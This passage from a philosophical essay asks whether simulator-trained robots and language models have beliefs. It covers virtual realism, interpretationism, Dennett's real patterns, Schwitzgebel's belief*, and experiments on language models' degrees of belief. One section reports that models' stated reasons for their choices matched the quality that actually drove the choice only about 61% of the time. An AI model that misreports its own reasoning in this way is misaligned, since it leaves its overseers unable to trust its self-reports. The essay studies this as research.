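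Beisbart also doesn't think the missing headset makes a difference. Someone could feed the stored results into a headset later without changing the simulation, and it would be odd if the galaxy began to exist only when somebody put the headset on. Most scientific simulations don't let users intervene while they run, but neither of Chalmers's reasons for identifying virtual objects with digital ones depends on intervention. Some calculations are even harder to classify. A computer can estimate an area by picking random points and counting how many fall inside it, and a user may think of this as throwing pebbles at a target. Either the program contains virtual pebbles because somebody could describe it that way, or whether they exist depends on how the user thinks of the calculation. Beisbart finds both answers implausible.

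Beisbart prefers to treat virtual objects as parts of a fiction. When children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears, the number of stumps settles how many bears there are in the game, but there are no bears in the wood. Similarly, the images on a screen or the processes in the hardware can settle what is true of Tina's cat even if there is no cat-like object. Chalmers (2020), in *The Virtual as the Digital*, replies to Beisbart and several other critics by developing his account of digital objects. He now says that virtual objects can depend on people's minds as well as on data structures, which helps with cases such as virtual money but doesn't obviously reduce the number of objects.

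Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, also defends a fictional reading, but only for worlds that people visit temporarily. Two people dressed as Gandalf and Frodo exist, have effects, don't depend on anyone's mind and needn't deceive anybody, but they aren't Gandalf and Frodo. A virtual car can therefore pass the same tests and still be a car only in a fiction. Koch grants Chalmers's conclusion about lifelong simulations for the sake of argument.

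These fictional readings explain what people are doing when they talk about Tina's cat, but not what the cleaning robot's table state is about, since the network isn't playing a game and has never been outside the simulator. Beisbart could say that the state is about hardware processes, which he accepts exist. The network would then have beliefs about something real, although calling that thing a table would be misleading.

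Beisbart (2024), in *Do Computer Simulations Include Digital Artifacts?*, raises a harder problem for beliefs. He argues that even for a single run of a program, the known facts often don't settle which objects the simulation contains and what properties they have. Suppose the robot's simulator draws the table from a detailed surface but detects collisions with a plain box that is slightly larger. The robot then registers a collision a few centimetres before it reaches the drawn edge. A network that keeps clear of the box is right about where the table ends if the table is the box, but slightly wrong if the table is the surface. A virtual realist may have to accept that the network's belief is about the two together, or that there is no exact answer.

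### What happens to a belief after installation

Even if all these objections fail, the engineers' remark doesn't follow. Chalmers says that if we have always lived in a virtual world, there are tables and they are virtual. But if we haven't, a virtual world contains "virtual tables, not tables". The engineers live outside the simulator, so their word "table" refers to physical tables. During training, they should say that the network knows where the virtual table is. The network has no concept of virtuality, because it has never encountered anything that isn't virtual. Once the engineers install it in a physical robot, there is no virtual table for it to know about.

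The content might change at once. If a state is about whatever is now causing it, the table state is about wooden tables as soon as light from one reaches the camera. The engineers' remark would then be true on the first day, but the difficulty about error would return, because if a laundry rack set off the state, the state would be about the laundry rack. The view also gives a strange result when someone moves from the real world into a simulation. Suppose a woman lived an ordinary life until last night, when kidnappers connected her to a simulation without her noticing. Chalmers says that her perceptual beliefs are now false. If content changed at once, they would be true, and the kidnappers wouldn't have deceived her about the chair she seems to be sitting on.

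Gradual change avoids that result. Philosophers call this slow switching, and their usual example is a traveller who is secretly moved to Twin Earth. At first her word "water" still refers to H2O, so she is wrong when she says that a river there contains water. After many years among the locals, she means XYZ and is right. By the same reasoning, the newly installed robot would mistake a wooden table for a virtual one. It would steer round the table perfectly, but its belief would be false, so it wouldn't yet know that a table was there.

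Gradual change makes sense for the traveller because she acquires new memories and talks to new people. The robot deals with more and more wooden tables, but its weights may never change after installation, so nothing in them would change on the day its belief becomes true. It may help to separate the robot's record of a particular table from its general category of tables. The wooden table caused the new record, so the record can be about that table from the start. The category came from training and might still be about virtual tables. The robot could then be right that *that thing* stands two metres from the window but wrong about what sort of thing it is.

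A third possibility is that part of the content is the same in both worlds. Chalmers suggests that there is a more basic, internal kind of content besides the kind that depends on surroundings. For the map network, this basic content might be that something at this position produces images of this sort and will stop the wheels. Virtual and wooden tables can both make that true, which would explain why the same steering works in both places. This is probably the content an engineer needs to predict the robot's path.

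This belief is weaker than the one the engineers attributed, since a pile of boxes might also make it true. It also carries over to the real flat only where the flat and the simulator have the same structure. If furniture in the simulator never moved, the network may have learned to treat tables as fixed, like walls. A real table on castors then fits only part of the role. Structuralism doesn't specify which parts a thing must fit to count as what the network's belief is about.

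The immediate-change, gradual-change and shared-content accounts all predict the same path round the table on the day of installation, because the network's weights are the same on all three. No measurement of the network will show which account is correct. Engineers can still find out which features of a table the network responds to, and so how much of the structure it responds to is shared by the simulator and the flat.

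### Abby, Billy and the coyotes

If content depends on both an agent and its surroundings, a complete description of both would help. Oved and colleagues propose to get one by building the agent and its world. They complain that ordinary thought experiments leave readers to imagine many details, which they do in ways that suit their own theories. A *computational thought experiment* replaces the story with a virtual agent in a virtual world, so its author must specify what is in the agent's mind, what is in the world and how the two affect each other.

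The opening example is set in a virtual world containing dogs, wolves, coyotes, cats and tigers. Two virtual toddlers, Abby and Billy, hear coyotes howling outside Granny's house at night. Each infers that a new kind of thing is making the noise and opens a mental file for it, a labelled store of information about that kind. Abby labels her file Ω and Billy his Ψ.

The next day Granny takes Abby to a desert zoo, where Abby sees coyotes. She doesn't realise that these furry animals made the noise, so she opens another file, θ. Abby now has two files for one kind of animal. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a similar case in 1979. A man named Pierre hears in France that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to a dirty part of London, and decides that London is ugly without realising that London is Londres. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

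Then the children see wolves on television. Abby thinks they look like the zoo animals and adds them to θ, which now covers two kinds of animal that she treats as one. Billy has never seen anything like them and opens a new file. He happens to label it ∆, the same label Granny uses for her coyote file, so matching labels don't show that two people are thinking about the same thing.

Oved and colleagues say there is no point in deciding whether Abby believes that coyotes are monsters. An observer who can see the whole simulation knows what each file contains, what caused it and how it affects what the child does. Such an observer would stop sorting beliefs into types, such as *the* belief that coyotes are monsters, and keep only the particular files, or *tokens*, in particular minds. For the cleaning robot, this would mean no longer asking whether the same belief survives installation. An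 engineer would instead describe one set of weights, along with the virtual tables that affected it during training and the wooden tables that affect it now.

That is good advice for anyone stuck on Pierre, but it doesn't replace a theory of content. Oved and colleagues say that some of the children's information about coyotes is false. The note "monster" in file Ω is false only if the file is about coyotes and not, say, whatever frightens Abby at night. The wolf in θ raises the same question as the laundry rack. The outside view gives us a complete list of causes and effects, but we still have to determine which of them the file is about.

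### How much the designer decides in advance

The story of Abby and Billy describes what such a simulation could contain. Members of the team maintain a platform called VoxWorld, built on a commercial game engine, in which virtual agents explore objects and learn about their properties. But Oved and colleagues ask the reader to suppose that a program called Abby opened a second file at the zoo, and they don't report a run in which this happened.

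Running the simulation would still leave many choices to the designer. The designer decides that there are coyotes and wolves, that members of each kind tend to share features, and that there is always a fact about which animal is which. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the actual world may not have such clear divisions, and say that researchers can experiment with that too. The designer also decides whether the children store information in files. Oved and colleagues mention that the children could instead have neural networks, with information spread over many units. Nobody could then simply open Ω and read it, and part of the outside view would depend on how well researchers could interpret the network. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, adds that virtual worlds always implement their source material selectively, so the designer also decides which features of coyotes the children can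 notice.

A simulation's designer may still not know beforehand whether Abby will ever merge Ω and θ, how many howling animals she must see first, or whether talking to Billy helps. We could learn something about the learning method in that world from those results. The existence of two kinds of animal wouldn't be a result, because the designer programmed it in. The same caution applies to the cleaning robot. Its network came to distinguish tables from walls, which may be a discovery about learning or may only reflect that the simulator drew every table in the same brown.

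Engineers who move an agent into the physical world also lose the designer's list of object kinds. They can measure where a glass shelf stands in the real flat, but no file records whether it is a table. They have to decide whether it counts as one before they can say whether the robot has made a mistake.

### Language models and simulated minds

Harnad requires a connection with actual things, but Oved and colleagues say that a causal connection with the outside world is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. They require an agent to have sensory and motor representations, to treat them as coming from outside itself, and to try to explain them with a model of an external world. A brain in a vat can meet this condition. Abby could too, if her designer builds her to look for the source of the howling. The map network plausibly meets it as well, because it keeps a record of things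 out of view. Nothing suggests that the reflex network treats its images as images *of* anything.

Oved and colleagues deny that language models meet the condition, even those that take in images. They argue that training on human-written text and camera images doesn't ground these models, because the models don't treat the text as something anyone meant to communicate, or the images as effects of anything outside the models. They conclude that the models' processing isn't representational. They also cite a 2024 study in which models could describe a ball or a coconut correctly but couldn't work out how a round object would affect the stability of a structure.

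That study only weakly supports such a general denial. It concerns models from 2024 or earlier, and a model that reasons poorly about balls may still represent them, but badly. The claim about how models treat their inputs would matter more, but Oved and colleagues describe no test for it. One might show a model two photographs of a room and ask why the chair is in a different place. If it answers that somebody moved the chair, it is at least behaving as though both photographs show the same room. Oved and colleagues could reply that it has only learned what people say about such photographs, and a single answer wouldn't refute them.

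They are more cautious about their own agents. They leave open whether these agents have minds, and their method can work whether or not they do. If children store information in something like files, a model of Abby could help to predict how children learn about animals, even if Abby herself has no beliefs. So the model's success in predicting what children do would not be evidence that Abby believes anything about coyotes, real or virtual.

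## The view that successful prediction is enough

*Interpretationists* think that an observer who can predict Abby's next move from her files already has all the evidence that matters for whether she has beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version of this view suited to AI, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On their version, a system has a given set of beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

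Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because a belief alone is not enough to predict an action. If the cleaning robot believes that there is a table ahead, it will turn aside if it wants to avoid collisions and drive on if it wants to ram the table. Both predictions assume that the robot is rational. The standard of predicting behavior "well enough" is vague, and much of the dispute about the view concerns how to make it more precise.

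### Thermostats

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended an early version of this view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he claimed that even thermostats can have beliefs. A thermostat can have exactly three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Each belief goes with an action, respectively turning the heating on, turning it off and leaving it alone. McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so that a machine could have beliefs without having a sense of humour or beliefs about its beliefs, and he didn't conclude that a thermostat has a mind.

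Saying that a thermostat has beliefs adds little to our understanding of it, since "the metal strip bends and closes the switch" is just as short. McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs was most useful for machines whose structure people don't know well, but he also gave reasons for doing it when an engineer has the complete program. The engineer usually can't observe what state the running program is in. Simulating it might be a billion times too slow or require facts about its surroundings that nobody has. A programmer can also trace a fault by asking which false belief would explain the mistake, then looking for the code that produced that belief. McCarthy conceded that these reasons all come from human limitations, so a critic could accept them all and still call belief a convenient fiction.

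He also doubted that anyone could write a single definition of belief to cover every machine in every world. He proposed judging a whole scheme for attributing beliefs by whether it is a good notion of belief for a particular machine in a particular world. A good scheme attributes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true. A scheme that was good for the robot's network in the simulator may therefore be bad for it in the flat.

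The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the thermostat to ask what such simple beliefs are about. Nothing in the device ties its three states to room temperature, since the same states could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to one. Dennett then imagined adding an eye to see people shivering, an ear to hear their complaints, and enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December. With each addition, the device would work in fewer other places, until its states could hardly be about anything except how warm the room is. By this reasoning, the map network's table state is more definitely about tables if the network can find them by sight, touch and memory of where they were.

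### Beliefs as real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered the charge that beliefs are only a convenient fiction by comparing them with centres of gravity. The position of a chair's centre of gravity determines whether the chair will tip over, even though nobody can find that point by sawing the chair open. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. That point is equally well defined, but there is no reason to take it seriously.

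Dennett explained the difference with a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along every row to make thick vertical bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing any dots that random noise has changed takes fewer. Ten bits are enough to locate one dot among 900, so nine wrong dots add about 90 bits to the short description. If the noise is so heavy that each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, describing the bars saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

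Beliefs are real in this sense if attributing them gives a shorter description of behaviour that still predicts it. The description can have exceptions, like the bars, and can leave out a lot of detail. In Dennett's chess example, treating an opponent as someone who wants to win usually rules out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, but the prediction is still far better than a guess. On this view a belief is a pattern in what an agent does, and nothing inside the agent has to resemble a sentence.

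### Superficialism and "belief" with an asterisk

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel uses *superficialism* for any view on which facts near the surface settle what a system believes. He counts interpretationism as one variety. A behavioural superficialist would say that a block of balsa wood finds plaid dungarees hideous if it could always act and react exactly like someone who does. Schwitzgebel compares belief with extraversion. Something in the brain makes a person extraverted, but extraversion consists in how the person tends to act and feel, so a being with a different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

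He supports the view with an argument about what we use the word "believes" for. Suppose that Trina believes that dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan has the same tendencies but a very different inner architecture. If we said that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would want a third word for what the two have in common. Everyone would soon use that third word, because it would be the useful one for practical purposes such as choosing birthday presents. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, draws a related distinction between "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, and "shallow" ones such as belief, which depend on it much less.

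Schwitzgebel requires conscious experience for full belief, so for AI he introduces belief*, which keeps the behavioural part and drops the experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it in answers to other questions, rarely contradicts it, and continues to do all this unless it receives contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then counted along the row and ended the same reply with cobalt. The model had no stable belief* on that subject, although its first sentence alone would have suggested one.

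Schwitzgebel's robot example is closer to the cleaning robot. A nurse's assistant robot has learned which drawer holds the pills, and somebody moves them while it is away. Attributing a false belief* to it predicts that it will go to the old drawer, as would a robot that follows a fixed route. But the attribution also predicts that the nurse's assistant will tell others that the pills are in that drawer and, when it finds the drawer empty, ask whether somebody has moved them and search for them instead of offering the patient an empty hand. He expects that people who work with such robots will drop the asterisk and just call these states beliefs.

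### The same test in the simulator and the flat

If prediction is the test for belief, it applies in the same way to simulated and physical robots. The engineers attribute a belief about the table, predict the robot's path, and check whether the robot follows it. On this view, Harnad's question of what connects the robot's states to the world matters only if the answer affects what the robot does. For the same reason, an interpretationist can say that there is no further fact about which of the three accounts of what the table state represents after installation is correct.

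Even an agent that exists only in a simulation could meet this standard. The simulated resident whose file contains "thinks there is milk" does not meet it, because she follows her script to the fridge even after someone tells her the milk has gone. A simulated resident who went to the shop instead, and who checked the fridge if she doubted what she had heard, would have a belief about milk by this standard.

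On this view, an attribution transfers if it worked in the simulator and still predicts what the robot does in the flat. That is easier to investigate than grounding, but still difficult, because the three control networks behave differently only once someone disturbs the flat. Interpretationists therefore have to consider what a system would do as well as what it has done, which means extrapolating from a sample of behaviour that usually comes from the simulator.

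An observer also has to interpret failures. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student memorised the questions. But the paper warns against drawing the same conclusion from every failure. Some language models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letter by letter, which is more like bad eyesight than bad reasoning. Similarly, if the robot hits a table in the flat, a smeared lens might explain the collision better than a missing belief. The warning is fair, but an observer who excuses every failure in this way can keep any attribution.

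### The objection that beliefs fit anything

Critics of interpretationism object that, with a free choice of beliefs and desires, anyone can make any behaviour look rational afterwards. When the route network drives into the moved table, an observer can say that it believed the table was in its old place. If the robot then backs off and hits the table again, the observer can say that perhaps it wanted to push the table aside. Even a stone on a hillside does what it would do if it believed it was in the best possible spot and wanted to stay there. According to one theorem, an observer can interpret every successful regulator as having beliefs, so it can't take much for a system to be interpretable in some way.

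Dennett's measure of patterns contains a reply. He considers a cheat who gives each picture a name, such as F, and claims to have transmitted 900 dots with one letter. This works only if the receiver already has a list that pairs names with pictures. A list that covers every possible picture needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and the longest of them take 900 bits, so the cheat has saved nothing. The observer who invents a new desire for every collision also saves nothing, because the list of desires is as long as the list of collisions.

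Millhouse (2021) turns the reply into a criterion. He proposes that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short computer program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. A program that interprets the map network as having beliefs about tables might be short, but one that interprets Searle's wall as running a word processor would have to include the word processor's entire history.

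An interpretationist can require a belief attribution to be simple, to follow rules that the observer has fixed beforehand, and to predict better than rival descriptions. Saying that a stone believes it is in the best spot fails the last requirement, because "it is a stone" predicts the same thing and also predicts what happens when somebody kicks it. The thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as having a belief works about as well as describing its bending strip.

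### One number for each case

Smolin, an economist, and Wilder, a machine-learning researcher, built requirements of this kind into an experiment with nine language models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was the profile of a real patient from a United States health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second domain was the game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves. The model received the transcript as one player saw it and had to judge another player. In the third domain, the model read about two conditions of a social-science experiment and had to judge which produced the higher average result.

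For each case Smolin and Wilder collected 16 kinds of output. Three were reports of how likely the unknown was, given as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening the patient, and twelve stated the stakes in one of three ways, each at four levels. At the 10% level, the model was told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%, or offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise, or told that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. These are the same problem for someone who cares only about the expected score, because 9p is greater than 1 − p whenever the probability p is above 10%. The other levels were equivalent to thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

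Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. The link between z and a yes-or-no decision a is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each kind of decision has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient, while z differs between patients. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. They fix the scale of z by assuming that the probabilities a model reports average out at z. They also assume that once z is known, one answer carries no further information about another, so z has to account for everything the answers have in common.

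Without the requirement on β, a single number could encode any set of answers. Thirteen yes-or-no answers have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations. An observer could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 slices, assign one combination to each, and then "explain" any behaviour by picking the matching slice afterwards. If higher z can only favour a yes and, for simplicity, there is no noise, each decision switches from no to yes at one point as z rises, so at most 14 combinations are possible. A model that accepts the bet but refuses screening for one patient, and does the reverse for another, can't fit this scheme wherever the switches are. The actual formula allows for noise, so it makes such combinations unlikely rather than impossible.

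### A worked prediction

Suppose that a model's three reports about a patient put z at 0.15, and that β is 3. (Both numbers are invented.) The observer wants to predict whether the model will recommend screening under the 10% instruction. If the model follows instructions, it is equally likely to say yes or no when z is exactly 0.10, which makes α equal to −3·logit(0.10), or 6.59. The formula then gives

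logit Pr(a = 1) = 6.59 + 3·logit(0.15) = 6.59 − 5.20 = 1.39

which is a probability of 80%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds, and for a less decisive model with β = 1.

| Threshold in the instruction | Chance of recommending screening, β = 3 | Chance of recommending screening, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 61% |
| 20% | 26% | 41% |
| 33.3% | 4% | 26% |

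Both models have the same degree of belief about the patient, but an observer can predict the first model's answers fairly confidently at most thresholds. With the second model, the observer is close to guessing at the thresholds in the middle of the table.

### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on one part of the cases and tested the predictions on a separate fifth. For each test case, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. Their main measure is *concordance*, which is how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their outputs (R²). Less capable models scored much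 lower.

They also tried two more flexible versions, one with a curve instead of a straight line and one with two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither predicted noticeably better. A second number could have captured something like general caution, so it is informative that adding one didn't help. But both versions are still belief models. A rule that predicted the decisions directly from the patient's age and blood pressure, with no belief in between, would be a more serious alternative.

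The results for new situations are harder to dismiss as an artefact of fitting. Here Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate parameters with a single pair for all framings and put the instructed threshold τ into the formula:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted it to two of the three ways of stating the stakes, to two of the three domains, or to both at once, and then predicted what was left out. For the best models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. An observer could learn how one of these models handles thresholds and bets about werewolves and social-science experiments, and then predict how it would respond to stated error costs about kidneys. Predictions lost much more accuracy for weaker models, so an observer has to study those models separately in each setting.

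Strong and weak models also used the number differently. In weak models, a higher z made a yes only slightly more likely. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed z, near the threshold in the instruction. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weak models may not hold their beliefs as probabilities. They don't conclude that these models have no degrees of belief, because the models' answers still tend to rise and fall together. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other outputs gave together. But in two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half the variation in reports on the same case depended on which passage of reasoning the model had written beforehand, which raises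 the question of what holds the belief.

These are good results for an interpretationist, but the test is fairly easy to pass. A pocket calculator that computed a risk from a patient's age and blood pressure, and compared it with a threshold the user typed in, would score almost perfectly in the medical domain. McCarthy could accept that the calculator has a belief about the patient, as a thermostat has one about the room. Anyone who finds that too generous will want the belief to affect a wider range of behaviour, of the kind Schwitzgebel describes, including what the system says unprompted and what it concludes about other matters. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

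### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

A belief about what matters in a decision should show up both in the choice and in the reason given for it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the two. They asked models to choose between two drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each quality was low, medium or high, and neither drug was better on every quality. The model had to pick the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the single most important quality. Two other themes used public policies and software instead of drugs. Each theme had 400 training problems and 100 test problems. They varied the order of presentation and repeated every prompt three times. They tested four families of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

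From the training choices they estimated how much weight each model gave to each quality. The probability p of choosing option A follows

logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f·d_f

where d_f is A's advantage on quality f, from −2 to 2, and β_f is the weight. Say that drug A is two levels better on efficacy but one level worse on both safety and durability, with invented weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and β₀ at zero. The sum is 1.8 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.6, which gives A a 65% chance. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so Freedman and Toni would call it the driver.

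The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test problems, more than two simpler rules did. Adding up the levels with equal weights predicted 69.2%, and counting which option was better on more qualities predicted 63.4%. No rule could have predicted every choice, because the models sometimes chose differently when the same problem appeared in a different order. The models also didn't focus on a quality just because it was in the prompt. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant quality in at most 0.3% of answers.

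But the quality that a model named as most important matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases. Part of the mismatch comes from close calls. The two differed in 11% of cases where one quality clearly outweighed the rest, compared with 42% where the top two were nearly level. To test whether the model's answer or the formula was wrong about the model's reasons in the remaining disagreements, Freedman and Toni took 314 such cases and removed one quality from the prompt at a time. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the quality that the model had named. This favours the formula, although the named quality evidently influenced some choices too.

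They conclude that the models have at most a weak, local kind of "superficial belief", which doesn't meet stricter standards such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. Even that conclusion may overstate the evidence for belief, because a large weight on efficacy could mean either that the model believes that efficacy is what improves patients' outcomes or that it favours effective drugs whatever the stated aim. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, and these choices don't separate the two. One could separate them by keeping the same drugs and changing the aim, for instance to getting as many patients as possible to finish the treatment. If the weights reflect beliefs about how to achieve the aim, they should shift towards adherence.

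The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how well models can report on themselves. Smolin and Wilder asked how likely something was, while Freedman and Toni asked why the model chose as it did. People, too, are often better at the first kind of question. The models also differed in size, which might partly explain the poorer reports. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the driver in 85% of the policy cases, but extended reasoning made the reports of one other model family worse.

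### From constructed decisions to deployment

Both studies use decision problems that the researchers constructed. Freedman and Toni invented their drugs and presented them as tables of levels, and their second setting, about protecting a hospital's computers, had the same artificial form. They say their results might not extend to richer decisions. Smolin and Wilder start from real patients, games and experiments, a considerable improvement, but their models still answered one question at a time, with the stakes stated and two options to choose from. In the kidney prompts, they also told the model to reason before answering. A model that writes "roughly 15%, which is above 10%, so screen" will score well, but in ordinary use perhaps nobody will ask it to write out that reasoning.

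Suppose an assistant summarises patients' records for a doctor. Nobody asks it for the probability of kidney disease or gives it a threshold. It reads forty pages and may or may not mention in its summary that a kidney test might be worthwhile. If it has the degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder would infer from their prompts, it should suggest a test more often for patients with a high z. Their success across domains gives some reason to expect this, since a memorised way of handling kidney questions wouldn't have helped with werewolves. But the new domains used the same kinds of question, and the summary is a different kind of task. The assistant might leave the test out because the doctor asked for a short summary, or because the record mentions kidneys only on page 31.

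An interpretationist can answer this with further measurement. A hospital could take a few hundred old records, obtain z from separate questions, and check whether z predicts which summaries mention the test. If it does, the attribution holds for that use too; otherwise, the belief was a real pattern only in the narrower range. This is a strength of the view, because an interpretationist knows exactly what evidence would settle whether a conclusion carries over to a new use.

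The method works less well where people most want a prediction. A hospital can check hundreds of routine summaries, but it has no examples of an emergency that has never happened. Like the map and route networks, two systems might agree on every summary anyone has checked and still differ in the emergency. The engineers could have told the two networks apart before any collision by checking whether each one kept a record of the table's position and used it to steer.

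## The view that belief needs an internal state with the right role

*Representationalists* would make that check even if the robot never hit anything. Good behaviour is evidence for the kind of internal state they require, but a system might behave just as well without one.

### A robot that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour's conversation without thinking. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. Its answers are as good as the programmers' own, but Block concluded that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

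A cleaning robot could work in the same way, using a *lookup table*, a list that pairs every possible sequence of camera images with a motor command. To write the list, the engineers run the map network on every sequence and record the command it gives. The list robot then does whatever the map network would do, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them clean. It even steers round an empty patch of floor if someone has moved the table from there while the robot wasn't looking. But the list robot has no record of where the table is. It stores only the images so far, which it uses to find the next command in the list.

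Nobody could build this robot, because its list would be too long. Even if the camera could deliver only ten different images and the robot chose a command only thirty times, the list would need more than 10³⁰ entries. An interpretationist might therefore set the case aside, or accept that the list robot has beliefs. Representationalists answer that a much shorter list can fool an actual observer, because it only has to cover the cases the observer tests.

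Networks do learn such lists. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Early in training, the network had memorised the answers to the training problems, so it got them all right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new problems too. By then it was adding by mapping the numbers onto a circle, and it had discarded the memorised answers. It gave the same answers to the training problems at both stages, though it could add only at the later one.

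New problems were enough to expose the memorising network, so an interpretationist can fairly say that this case only calls for more behavioural tests. But we can run only so many tests, and the method that Nanda and colleagues found inside the late network also gives evidence about how it would answer problems that nobody has tried.

### One record with many effects

The list robot has no single state that is used for many purposes. Suppose an engineer changes the map network's record so that it puts the table by the door instead of the window. If the record works as a belief, the path from the kitchen and the path to the charger both change in the way that would make sense if the table stood by the door. In the list robot, the engineer would have to rewrite every entry in which the table matters, and a mistake in one entry would not change the others.

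According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosopher Jerry Fodor required representations to cause behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning. They accept that there may be no exact answer to how close the match must be, and that a Roomba may meet some of the conditions for representation to some degree.

The record need not sit in a central store. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple reflexes and said that they needed no explicit representation of the world. In one robot, Allen, one layer avoided objects, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. But another robot, Toto, built a map as it wandered and kept track of its place on it. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that Brooks had given up central control but not representation. A representationalist can accept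 that such robots have beliefs, but might not always be able to say what they believe. If one layer represents the table as being by the window and another represents it as being by the door, the robot as a whole may have no belief about where the table is.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the requirement into testable conditions. They doubt that behaviour alone will reveal what a language model believes, partly because nobody can pay a model for winning a bet. Smolin and Wilder's results make this doubt look too strong, since their best models accepted and refused unpaid bets in a regular way. But Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that researchers can inspect and change the numbers inside a model far more precisely than anything in a human brain, which is still a good reason to look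 inside the model.

They look for a feature of the model's internal activity that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when it produces text. The better such a mark meets four conditions, *accuracy*, *coherence*, *uniformity* and *use*, the more it resembles a belief. For each condition, an invented case in which a mark meets only the other three shows what that condition adds.

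Accuracy means that the mark is right about most questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Suppose a model has read only the encyclopaedia of an invented kingdom. Its mark obeys logic, works the same way for rivers and kings, and guides everything the model writes, but it is wrong about almost everything in our world. Many philosophers would say that this model has beliefs and that they are false. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this difficulty. They prefer to test whether the marks are true, rather than reasonable given the evidence, because researchers can check truth more easily and because true beliefs explain why a model succeeds. They add that reasonableness might be the better test for models trained on specially made data. The cleaning robot is such a model, since all its evidence came from a simulator.

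A coherent mark is logically consistent, stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". A mark could be right about simple affirmative sentences on every subject, and the model could rely on it, yet "Paris is not the capital of France" could get the same mark as "Paris is the capital of France". Such a mark may only register that these words belong together. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar fault in a *probe*, a small separate model trained to tell from a language model's activity whether a sentence is true. It was right about more than 80% of common facts, but only 40 to 60% once they added negated sentences. This shows that the probe hadn't found a mark for truth, but the language model might still have one.

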